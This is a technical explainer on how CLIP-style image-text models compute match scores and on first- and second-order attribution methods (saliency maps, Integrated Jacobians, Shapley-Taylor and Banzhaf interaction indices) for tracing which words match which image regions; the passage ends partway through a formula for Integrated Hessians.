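# Second-order attribution in CLIP: explaining which words the model matches to which image regions

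## How CLIP scores a caption against an image

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a type of neural network that takes an image and a text and returns a single score for how well they match. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in 2021, and other groups have since built many more with the same design. Second-order attribution methods explain the score by estimating, for each pair of a caption word and an image region, how much of it comes from the two together.

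CLIP is a dual encoder, a model that encodes two inputs separately and compares only the resulting vectors, which are lists of numbers. One encoder processes the image and the other processes the text. This separation reduces the computation needed for search. As Moeller, Tilli and colleagues note in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024), the owner of an image collection can encode every item once, store the vectors, and compare each new query with them. The separation also makes the model hard to explain. In a network that processes words and image regions together, a researcher can at least look up the internal weights that connect a given word to a given region. CLIP has no such weights, because it combines the two inputs only when it compares their final vectors.

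### From image and caption to two vectors

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP with two kinds of image encoder, an older convolutional one and the vision transformer. Work on pair attribution mostly concerns the vision transformer.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into a grid of square patches. The number at the end of a model's name is the width of each patch in pixels. ViT-B/32 is a base-sized vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, so it divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 7 × 7 = 49 patches. ViT-B/16 uses 16-pixel patches and divides the same image into 14 × 14 = 196. The encoder converts the pixels of each patch into a vector and adds information about the patch's position in the grid. OpenAI's models add one more vector, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image.

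These vectors then pass through a stack of attention layers. In each layer, the encoder updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the vectors, using weights it computes from the vectors themselves. After twelve layers, the vector at a patch showing the dog's ear may also carry information about the rest of the dog and the sand. The last step, pooling, reduces the vectors to one. OpenAI's vision transformers pool by keeping only the final state of the class token.

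The text encoder takes the caption as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152 entries. Common words are usually single tokens, so the example caption has six, but rarer words may be split into several. The encoder adds one marker before the caption and another after it, then runs the sequence through its own attention layers. In these layers, each token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The closing marker comes last, so it can draw on the whole caption, and its final state serves as the pooled vector for the text.

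A linear projection (multiplication by a learned matrix) then maps each pooled vector into a shared space, which has 512 dimensions in ViT-B/32. The 49 patches and six tokens are now represented by two lists of 512 numbers, one for the image and one for the caption.

### The score

The model compares the two vectors by their cosine similarity. Write g(a) for the vector of image a and h(b) for the vector of caption b. The score is

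s(a, b) = g(a) · h(b) / (‖g(a)‖ ‖h(b)‖)

The dot in the numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors (normalisation) makes the score depend only on their directions. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Here is a made-up example with three dimensions instead of 512. The dog photograph has the vector (2, 1, 2), the caption "a dog with a red ball" has (1, 2, 2), and the caption "a plate of pasta" has (2, 1, −2). All three vectors have length 3.

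| Caption | Coordinate products | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog with a red ball | 2 + 2 + 4 | 8 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| a plate of pasta | 4 + 1 − 4 | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |

In practice, an image's cosines with different captions are close together, and for OpenAI's models a good caption often scores only around 0.3. The model therefore multiplies the cosine by a learned constant. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) puts this constant at about 100 for CLIP, so cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 become 30 and 25. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two competing captions, a gap of five points gives the better one a probability above 99%.

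The table also shows that the score already divides exactly into parts, one per coordinate. The third coordinate supplies 4 of the 8 points for the dog caption. But that coordinate doesn't correspond to a particular word or image region, because its value in the image vector depends on every patch, and its value in the caption vector depends on every token. Getting from coordinates back to patches and tokens is the hard part of explaining the score.

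### Training on whole captions

Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow. They switched to contrastive training, where the model has the easier task of predicting "only which text as a whole is paired with which image". They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained on them in batches of 32,768. For each batch, the model scores every image against every text. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the 32,768 true pairs and lower those of the more than one billion other combinations. The loss applies the softmax twice, once to pick the right text for each image and once to pick the right image for each text.

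This procedure uses no labels that match words to regions. The caption "a dog with a red ball" comes without boxes around the dog or the ball. The model can lower its loss by using any cue that separates the right caption from the other 32,767 in the batch. If no other caption in the batch mentions a ball, the model gains little from locating the ball in the photograph. If most photographs of red balls also show grass or sand, the background may be as useful a cue as the ball.

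CLIP still learns some correspondence between image regions and text. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) split CLIP's image vector into a sum of contributions from individual patches, layers and attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer). By comparing the patch contributions with text vectors, they located objects well enough to build a segmenter, a program that outlines objects, without training it on outlines. The image encoder therefore retains information about where things are, but this result doesn't show how much the model uses that information when it scores a particular caption.

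### The CLIP family

Researchers have applied pair attribution to several families of dual encoders, which differ mainly in their training data and loss function.

OpenAI published the weights of its CLIP models but not the 400 million image-text pairs it trained them on. OpenCLIP is an open-source reimplementation. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reports OpenCLIP models trained on up to two billion pairs from LAION, a public dataset. Their performance grew with scale in a different pattern from OpenAI's models, despite identical architectures and similar training recipes, and the paper attributes the difference to the data. Other OpenCLIP models were trained on different datasets, so two "OpenCLIP" results may come from models that aren't comparable.

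With MetaCLIP, researchers at Meta tried to rebuild OpenAI's dataset from its brief published description. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, kept the architecture and training schedule fixed and changed only the data. They assembled a list of 500,000 words and phrases, searched a web crawl for captions containing them, and capped the number of pairs each entry could contribute, at 20,000 for the 400-million-pair set. Without the cap, a few common words would dominate. The word "photo" alone matched 54 million times in their pool. Xu and colleagues point out that the makers of LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which pairs to keep. OpenCLIP models trained on LAION are therefore not fully independent of the original.

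SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, changes the loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the competition within a batch by a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair. The model multiplies the cosine by a learned constant t, adds a learned offset b, and turns the result into a probability of a match:

P(match) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t·s + b))

CLIP's softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score in a batch would leave the loss unchanged, and nothing in training makes a cosine of zero mean "unrelated". SigLIP's loss does set a threshold between match and mismatch, but its position depends on the learned offset and need not be zero either.

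*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss and adds training tasks. Tschannen and colleagues attached a temporary text-generating module to the patch vectors before pooling. This module learned to write captions, to predict the box around the region that a phrase describes, and to describe the region inside a given box. The phrases were short word sequences from the images' web captions and entries from a fixed list of object categories, and an automatic object detector supplied the matching boxes. SigLIP 2 is therefore a partial exception to the rule that no label connects words to regions, since the box labels shape the image encoder but the text encoder still learns from whole captions. SigLIP 2 also pools differently, using a final attention layer to form a learned weighted combination of all the patch vectors instead of using a class token.

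### Where the encoders are in use

Some applications use the score directly. Image search returns the images whose vectors score highest against the query. In zero-shot classification, the user writes one caption per category ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the category whose caption scores highest, with no further training. Dataset builders use the score to discard badly captioned images from web collections, a practice that *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines. Among more recent applications, *Meta-CLIP* (2026), a medical system unrelated to Meta's MetaCLIP, applies CLIP-style training to chest X-rays and CT scans, and *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the models to study where people look.

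The image encoders are also used in larger vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in free text. *Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a multilingual successor to MetaCLIP, lists this use alongside classification and retrieval. LLaVA-1.5, an influential open model, connects an OpenAI CLIP encoder to a language model through a small two-layer network (*Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy*, 2026). Newer systems tend to use SigLIP 2. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by how well language models perform with them, and SigLIP 2 variants hold the first nine places.

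These larger systems normally drop the text encoder, so they don't compute the CLIP score. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, a SigLIP 2 encoder turns each 384-pixel tile of an image into 729 vectors, and the language model receives a compressed version of those vectors but no cosine. An explanation of the CLIP score can therefore show what an encoder tends to confuse, but not why a chatbot built on that encoder gave a particular answer.

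### Attribution and the question it has to answer

An attribution is a number that estimates how much one part of an input contributed to the model's output. A patch's contribution is relative to what the model would have computed without it, so the method measures contributions as changes from a reference input, which is an uninformative image or text. Moeller and colleagues use a black image and a row of padding tokens, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Baniecki and colleagues replace individual patches with a uniform neutral value and switch off individual words in the text encoder's attention.

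Suppose the dog photograph and its caption have a scaled score of 28, and replacing the photograph with a black reference image lowers the score to 19. An attribution over patches might then divide the nine-point difference among the 49 patches. A different reference image could change that difference, and therefore the attributions.

Dividing the points among patches produces a saliency map, a heatmap over the image. For the example caption, the map might be bright on the dog and the ball, but it would not show whether the ball patches raised the score because of the word "ball", "red" or "dog". Second-order attribution is meant to show which words the model matched to which regions when the score is high. It assigns one number to each pair of token and patch, which makes 294 numbers for 49 patches and six tokens, or 5,880 for ViT-B/16 with a 30-token caption.

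A high score can rest on the wrong match. When Baniecki and colleagues applied FIxLIP, their pair attribution method, to one image and caption, the strongest link was between the word "doll" and a patch showing the printed word "dollar". A user could not tell from the score or a heatmap of important patches that the model had connected "doll" to text with a similar spelling.

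## First-order saliency maps and what they leave out

A first-order attribution gives one number to each image patch or caption token. To use a first-order method on a dual encoder, a researcher holds one input fixed. If the caption is fixed at "a dog with a red ball", the score depends only on the image, so any single-input method can explain it. Fixing the image instead gives scores for the tokens. The two runs produce a heatmap over the image and a list of word scores, but they don't show which words the model matches to which regions.

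### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest maps use the gradient of the score, which lists its derivative with respect to each input value. Each derivative measures how much the score would change if one pixel value rose slightly. These maps are still in use. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), a study of image retrieval with long descriptions, takes the absolute value of each derivative, combines the three colour channels and blurs the result into a heatmap. *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) draws gradient maps for medical images, using the patch vectors at the fourth-to-last layer instead of pixels.

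A derivative measures how sensitive the score is to an input, which can differ from how much the input contributes to the score. Gradient times input estimates the contribution by multiplying each derivative by the input's value. This is exact in a linear model. If the score is 3x + 2y, with x = 2 and y = 1, the contributions are 6 and 2. In a neural network it can fail completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, so gradient times input assigns x a contribution of 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1.

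Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from a reference input r to the actual input. For pixel value i of image a, with caption b held fixed, the attribution is

IG_i = (a_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(r + α(a − r), b)/∂a_i dα

In the one-variable example, with a reference of 0, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct total. In general, the attributions add up to s(a, b) − s(r, b), a property called completeness. For the dog photograph and the black reference image, the pixel attributions add up to the nine-point difference, and the sum within each patch is that patch's share. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

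Completeness requires attributions to sum to the change in the model's output, but it doesn't determine how to divide that change among the inputs. For example, when the inputs to min(x, y) go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises by 1, and integrated gradients credits all of it to x. A method that switches on one input at a time, and averages over both orders, gives x and y half each. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement between attribution methods to choices of this kind. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

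### Relevance from attention weights

In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) build maps from the weights in the attention layers. Because a large weight on a patch doesn't mean that the patch raised the score, they multiply each weight by the derivative of the score with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the attention heads. This gives one table, Ā, for each layer.

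Another table, R, keeps track of how relevant each patch is to each vector. It starts as the identity matrix, in which every patch is relevant only to itself. Each layer then updates it:

R ← R + ĀR

The product ĀR passes on relevance from earlier layers. If the class token draws on the ear patch in layer 12, and the ear patch drew on the sand in layer 3, the sand receives some of the relevance. After the last layer, the class token's row of R is the saliency map.

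Chefer and colleagues also designed their method to explain models whose words and patches attend to each other. For those models, it keeps a table of relevance between words and patches, which starts at zero and changes only in layers that connect the two modalities. CLIP has no such layers, so the table would stay at zero, leaving only one map for the image and one for the text.

### Grad-ECLIP

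Attention-based maps often look sparse and confusing on CLIP, because its attention weights concentrate on very few patches. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, describe a method, first presented in 2024, that addresses this. It starts from the last attention layer, where the class token collects information from the patches. Patch i supplies a vector v_i, the layer gives it a weight λ_i, and the weighted sum o = Σ λ_i v_i feeds into the image vector. The method then takes four steps:

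1. Calculate w_c, the derivative of the score with respect to coordinate c of o.
2. Approximate the score by the weighted sum Σ w_c o_c.
3. Substitute the definition of o, which splits this sum into one term per patch, λ_i Σ w_c v_ic.
4. Set negative terms to zero. The result is the attribution of patch i.

With CLIP's own weights, the map would be as sparse as the attention. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the raw similarities from which the layer calculates its weights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They also run the layer with a single attention head instead of the usual twelve. These changes make the maps more readable, but the attributions no longer add up to the score, and the λ_i are not the weights CLIP used. For captions, Zhao and colleagues start the same steps from the closing marker and add up the maps from the last eight layers.

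The maps were tested by deletion and insertion on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.5% and records how fast CLIP's classification accuracy falls. Insertion adds them to an empty image and records how fast accuracy rises. Each score is the accuracy averaged over 100 steps, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The table below also includes a more recent method, Concept Cluster Importance.

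| Method (ViT-B/16, correct class name as text) | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention weights alone | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.336 | 0.361 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| Concept Cluster Importance | 0.181 | 0.418 |

### Blocking regions instead of taking gradients

Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), introduced in *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, November 2025), groups an image's patches by the similarity of their vectors, so that one cluster might cover the dog and another the sand. It then blocks attention to one cluster at a time, in every layer and head, and recalculates the score. A cluster's importance is the drop in the score when that cluster is blocked, divided by the sum of the drops for all clusters. Every patch in the cluster receives the same value.

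CCI doesn't rely on a gradient at a single point, and its maps cover whole objects where gradient maps are often speckled. It leads the table by a large margin, though some of that lead may exist because the method resembles the test. Both remove parts of the image and measure the effect.

*TraceCLIP* (2026) keeps more information about each patch. It takes the vector that a patch adds to the class token through attention and projects it into the space that images and captions share. A user can then compare this vector with any text vector without running the image encoder again. But the method still uses a single vector for the whole text, so each comparison gives one number per patch.

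### Why two maps don't determine the pairs

The case against first-order maps starts from the dot product in the score, where each term multiplies a factor from the image by one from the caption. Moeller and colleagues point out that the prediction therefore depends on combinations of features across the two inputs, not on the features of either input alone. This means an image feature has no fixed contribution. In the three-dimensional example from the previous section, the photograph's third coordinate added 4 points with the dog caption and subtracted 4 with the pasta caption.

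An image saliency map gives each region a single value that combines its contributions with all the words in the caption. In a simplified dual encoder, the image vector is the sum of one vector per region, the caption vector is the sum of one vector per word, and the score is their plain dot product. The score is then a sum of dot products, one for each word and region, which can be arranged in a table with a row for each word and a column for each region. Gradient times input gives a region the dot product of its vector with the caption vector, which is the total of that region's column. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives the same value. The text map gives the row totals.

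Different tables can have the same totals. Take the words "dog" and "ball" and two image regions, D showing the dog and B showing the ball. In the first table, each word matches the region that shows its object.

| Matched | D | B | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ball | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Column total | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the other, "dog" draws equally on both regions and "ball" matches only the dog.

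| Crossed | D | B | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| ball | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Column total | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both tables can arise in the simplified encoder. Let "dog" have the vector (1, 0) and "ball" the vector (0, 1). Region vectors of (0.2, 0) for D and (0, 0.1) for B produce the matched table, while (0.1, 0.1) for D and (0.1, 0) for B produce the crossed one. Both cases have the same image vector, (0.2, 0.1), the same score, 0.3, and the same heatmap and word scores, even though "ball" matches region B only in the matched table.

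The ambiguity grows with the size of the table. For the 294 pairs in the dog example, the row and column totals give 55 numbers, of which 54 are independent because both sets add up to the same score. That leaves 240 numbers undetermined. In the other direction, adding up a table of pairs gives a saliency map, and Baniecki and colleagues prove a weighted version of this for FIxLIP.

Real encoders mix information between patches and between tokens, so their saliency maps are not exact totals of any table of patch-token scores. Grad-ECLIP's attributions don't sum to any specific quantity. But the maps still have only one number per patch and one per token, so they can't show which words the model matches to which regions. Zhao and colleagues accept this limit and leave linking each important word to each important region for future work.

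Integrated gradients can be applied to dual encoders such as CLIP. With the caption fixed, the score is a differentiable function of the image, and the method divides the score across the image as completely as it would for any other such function. The attributions are valid, but they don't show which word each region matched. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* therefore overstates the problem when it calls integrated gradients "not applicable to dual encoders".

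### The one-word caption

An obvious workaround is to shorten the caption. To find the region CLIP matches to "ball", a user can enter "ball" as the whole caption and draw a saliency map for that caption.

In the simplified encoder this works perfectly. The map for "ball" gives 0 to D and 0.1 to B in the matched case, and 0.1 to D and 0 to B in the crossed case. Two one-word maps recover the whole table. There is some evidence that CLIP behaves this way too. On 60 photographs, Zhao and colleagues compared Grad-ECLIP's map for a two-word phrase, such as "young horse", with the sum of its maps for the separate words. For phrases that fitted the photograph, the average cosine similarity was 0.975 for adjectives with nouns and 0.981 for verbs with nouns. Taking the higher of the two word maps at each point did almost as well (0.962 and 0.974), so the test only weakly favours addition. It also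 used only two-word phrases.

However, a map for "ball" explains the score of the caption "ball", not the score of "a dog with a red ball". Even in the simplified encoder, the one-word scores no longer sum to the combined score once the model normalises its vectors. The image then has a cosine of 0.89 with "dog", 0.45 with "ball" and 0.95 with the two together. *Expandable Modality Experts* also includes maps that explain a different score from the classifier's, because some of its heatmaps accompany classifiers that use only the image. The researchers supplied a prompt such as "Tumor, medical image" just to draw the map, and they say plainly that it explains the similarity between image and prompt, which the classifier never calculated.

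Shortening the caption to a single word also removes that word's context. In CLIP's text encoder, "bat" after "a boy swinging a" can have a different internal state from "bat" alone, which could also refer to the animal. A map for "bat" alone shows how CLIP handled the ambiguous word. For words like "with" or "left", which mostly describe relations between other things, it is hard to say what a one-word map would mean.

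One-word maps are also easy to misread because they light up for objects that aren't in the image. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) show maps for the query "sheep" that highlight the animals in a photograph of a horse and a dog. They attribute this to overlap between text vectors. Across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the average cosine was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10. If "sheep" and "horse" have a cosine of 0.6, the "sheep" vector is 0.6 times the "horse" vector plus a remainder, so a method that is linear in the text vector produces a "sheep" map containing 0.6 times the "horse" map.

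The linearity is only approximate for methods like Chefer's, which set negative values to zero, but the effect shows up there too. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, Chefer's map overlapped the object by 48.7% when the query named the object and by 44.9% when it named something absent. Bilgiç and colleagues call such highlights hallucinations. The highlights may still explain the score accurately, since the horse could well raise the image's similarity to "sheep", but they don't show that CLIP detected a sheep.

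A better version of the idea keeps the caption and masks words within it. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, compute the Grad-ECLIP map for every subset of the caption's words. The value for a word and a patch is the average change in the patch's attribution when the word is added to a subset, weighted as in the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players. For each patch, these values add up to its attribution with the full caption minus its attribution with every word masked. A six-word caption requires 64 maps. Because each word appears alongside the others, the method addresses the complaint about context. It also gives one number per word and patch, which makes it a second-order method built from first-order maps. It does much better than the plain maps on images with several objects.

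### When a first-order map is enough

In zero-shot classification, the caption often names a single thing, as in "a photo of a dog". There is then little matching to do between words and regions, and an image map shows which regions raised the score for that category. Agarwal and colleagues used CCI this way to test whether CLIP's classification errors come from relying on the background. They compared the maps with object outlines and classed only 9.1% of ImageNet errors as background-driven. Confusion between visually similar categories, such as two species of ape, accounted for 46.6%. This analysis depends on where the evidence was, so a table of word-region pairs would add little.

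Text maps can show which kinds of words most affect CLIP's scores. Zhao and colleagues averaged Grad-ECLIP's word scores for the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of photo captions and compared them with human ratings of how concrete each word is. Concrete words scored higher, and concreteness explained about a third of the variation (r² = 0.32). First-order maps can also help people predict CLIP's scores. Zhao and colleagues asked 34 participants which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. Accuracy rose from 67.6% without explanations to 80.0% with Grad-ECLIP's image and word maps.

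The maps are least useful for captions that mention several objects or attributes. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* draws a single heatmap for a description full of details about signs, colours and materials, so a bright patch can't be traced to any one of them. A dark patch can also mislead, because a region that adds 0.2 to the similarity score through "dog" and subtracts 0.2 through "ball" has a total of zero, which makes CLIP appear to have ignored it.

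## What counts as an interaction between a word and an image region

Two parts of an input interact when the effect of one on the score depends on whether the other is present. Suppose adding the ball patches to a photograph raises CLIP's score by four points when the caption contains "ball" and by one point when it doesn't. The extra three points come from the word and the patches together. A pair attribution estimates this extra amount for one token and one patch.

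Whether two inputs interact depends on how the model combines their effects. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) distinguishes interactions from correlations between inputs. Dogs and grass, for example, often appear in the same photographs, but they don't interact in a model that simply adds one effect for the dog and another for the grass.

### The mixed difference

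The simplest measure of interaction compares four scores. Write f(a, b) for the score of image a with caption b, r_a for the reference image and r_b for the reference text. The mixed difference is

f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

In the earlier example, the dog photograph scored 28 with its caption and the black image scored 19. Suppose that when padding tokens replace the caption, the photograph scores 20 and the black image scores 17.

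| | Caption | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 28 | 20 |
| Black image | 19 | 17 |

Replacing the black image with the photograph adds nine points when the caption is present and three when it isn't. The mixed difference is 28 − 19 − 20 + 17 = 6. A saliency map for the image would divide all nine points among the patches, including the three that the photograph adds without the caption.

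When the score is a dot product of two encoders, f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b), the mixed difference factorises:

[g(a) − g(r_a)] · [h(b) − h(r_b)]

Multiplying this out gives the four scores again. For example, suppose the photograph and caption have the vectors (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2), and their references have (1, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 1). The four dot products are 8, 5, 4 and 2, so the mixed difference is 8 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 1. The photograph differs from its reference by (1, 1, 0) and the caption from its reference by (1, 0, 1), and the dot product of these differences is also 1. The same holds for the cosine if g and h are the normalised vectors.

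The factorisation depends on each encoder processing only its own input. Moeller and colleagues use this separation to derive Integrated Jacobians, a method that divides the mixed difference among token-patch pairs.

The mixed difference also works for a single word and a single patch, with everything else held fixed. If S is the set of other patches left visible and T the set of other tokens, it equals

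[g(S with the patch) − g(S)] · [h(T with the word) − h(T)]

In the simplified encoder of the previous section, the image vector was a sum of region vectors, so adding a region always changed it by the same amount. The mixed difference for "ball" and the ball region therefore equals their entry in the word-region table: 0.1 in the matched case and 0 in the crossed case. In a real encoder, the change depends on what else is visible. The dog example has 48 other patches and five other tokens, which can be present or absent in 2⁵³ combinations, or about nine quadrillion. A definition of the interaction between one word and one patch therefore has to specify which of these combinations to include and how to weight them.

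### Interactions within the caption and within the image

Each of CLIP's encoders mixes its own tokens or patches nonlinearly, which creates intra-modal interactions. Cross-modal interactions arise in the final step, when the model multiplies the image vector by the caption vector.

Take a photograph of a sausage in a bun, and suppose it scores 29 with "hot dog", 20 with "hot", 21 with "dog" and 19 with both words masked. The mixed difference between the two words is 29 − 20 − 21 + 19 = 7, although the image never changed. In terms of vectors, it is

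g(a) · [h(hot dog) − h(hot) − h(dog) + h(neither)]

The bracket would be zero if the text encoder gave each word its own vector and added the vectors. CLIP's text encoder instead processes "dog" in the context of "hot", so the vector for "hot dog" can differ from the sum of the vectors for "hot" and "dog" alone.

Normalisation produces intra-modal interactions even when an encoder adds up its word vectors. In the simplified encoder, the image had a cosine of 0.89 with "dog", 0.45 with "ball" and 0.95 with the two together. If an empty caption counts as 0, the mixed difference between the words is 0.95 − 0.89 − 0.45 = −0.39. It is negative because the cosine can't exceed 1 and "dog" alone already brings it close to that limit, not because the words conflict.

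With 49 patches and six tokens, there are 1,485 possible pairs, of which 294 are cross-modal and 1,191 intra-modal. Integrated Jacobians covers only the cross-modal pairs, while FIxLIP, the masking-based method of Baniecki and colleagues, can estimate both kinds. Moeller and colleagues use "intra-modal" differently, for pairs that link two separate captions or two separate images, which they compare by running both through the same encoder.

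Intra-modal effects also complicate the cross-modal scores. The seven-point bonus for "hot dog" probably depends on the sausage being visible. If so, it is a joint effect of two words and an image region, and a method that reports only pairs has to divide it among pairs or leave part of it out.

### The Möbius transform

A complete account would give every group of features its own score. Put all patches and tokens in one list, and let v(S) be the model's score when the features in S keep their values and the rest take their reference values. The Möbius transform gives group S the part of v(S) that its smaller subgroups don't explain:

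m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of features in S. For a single feature, m is the change in score from adding that feature to a fully masked input. For a pair, m is the mixed difference with everything else masked. Summing m over all subsets of S, including the empty set, equals v(S).

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, extended the transform to models with continuous inputs and proved that it is the only method, among those that score groups of every size, to meet four conditions:

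- The scores add up to the total change in output (completeness).
- A group gets nothing if it contains a feature that never affects the output.
- A group's score stays the same after adding a second function to the model, if the group's score for that function is zero.
- A group gets nothing if varying its members has no effect while all other features are at their reference values.

If we accept these conditions, there is one correct answer, but it is far too long to use because it covers every group of features. The dog example has 55 features and therefore 2⁵⁵ groups, about 36 quadrillion. Practical methods stop at pairs and differ mainly in how they handle the effects of larger groups.

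### Shapley-Taylor and faithful indices

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) introduces the Shapley-Taylor index. To calculate it for pairs, we start with every feature masked and reveal the features one at a time in random order. For each pair, we calculate the mixed difference against a background of the features revealed before either member. The pair's score is the average of this difference over all orders. A single feature's score is the effect of revealing it in the fully masked input.

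This index satisfies four axioms carried over from the Shapley value: completeness, linearity (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores), symmetry (interchangeable features get equal scores) and dummy (a feature that doesn't interact with others gets only its own effect). These axioms allow only one solution for single features but many for pairs, so Dhamdhere and colleagues added a fifth, interaction distribution, which stops the effects of larger groups from going to single features, so that a three-way effect must go entirely to pairs.

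Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, chose a different additional requirement. They treat the explanation as a simple model that should predict the score of any masked input:

v(S) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the features in S and the second over the pairs in S. The method picks the values that minimise the weighted squared error over all masks. With the weights of the faithful Shapley index, the fit must be exact for the full input and the fully masked input, and masks close to either extreme count more than those in between. The faithful Banzhaf index weights all masks equally. It does not satisfy completeness, but its pair score is simply the unweighted average of the pair's mixed difference over all backgrounds. FIxLIP uses a weighted version of the Banzhaf index.

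For a dual encoder, the Banzhaf average also factorises, because the image and text backgrounds vary independently. The score for a word and a patch is the dot product of the patch's average effect on the image vector and the word's average effect on the caption vector.

The indices can disagree about even a very simple interaction. Suppose the score rises by c only when "hot", "dog" and a sausage patch are all present. The Möbius transform gives c to the group of three and zero to everything else. The formulas for the other indices give:

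| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | c/3 | c |
| Faithful Shapley | −c/6 | c/2 | c |
| Faithful Banzhaf | −c/4 | c/2 | 3c/4 |

The faithful Banzhaf index also has a constant, e₀ = c/8, so it predicts 7c/8 for the full input. Single features have negative values, even though no feature lowers the score, because these values compensate for the pair values. For example, when only "hot" and "dog" are present, the true effect is zero, and the negative single-feature values partly cancel the c/2 for that pair.

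Tsai and colleagues show that the indices can differ in sign. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two. Each worker adds 1 to the output, but each pair subtracts 0.1 because they may not cooperate. The natural pair score is about −0.1. The faithful Shapley index gives −0.091 and the faithful Banzhaf index gives −0.113, but Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. Because a lone worker produces nothing, Shapley-Taylor assigns every individual a score of 0 and divides the full output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs.

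This is a serious problem for CLIP, where the fully masked input corresponds to the empty workplace. One visible patch on a blank background is an unusual image, and its score may be a poor guide to the patch's effect in a complete photograph. Shapley-Taylor bases single-patch scores entirely on such images, and because of completeness, any distortion in those scores carries over to the pair scores.

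The faithful indices also give counterintuitive results. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority vote, where the output is 1 if at least two of three features are present. They argue that this is purely an interaction because no feature has an effect alone. In line with this, Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3 to each pair and nothing to single features. The faithful Shapley formula instead gives 1/3 to each feature and nothing to the pairs. The pairs get nothing because a second feature helps the first when the third is absent but makes it redundant when the third is present, and these effects cancel in the average. These scores are the best available fit to the masked outputs, but they don't show that a single feature has no effect by itself.

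### Integrated Hessians and leakage

Integrated Hessians finds interactions from derivatives instead of masks. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the integrated gradients attribution of feature i. This attribution is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to it a second time, to measure how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features of an input x with reference r, the result is

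Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f(r + αβ(x − r))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

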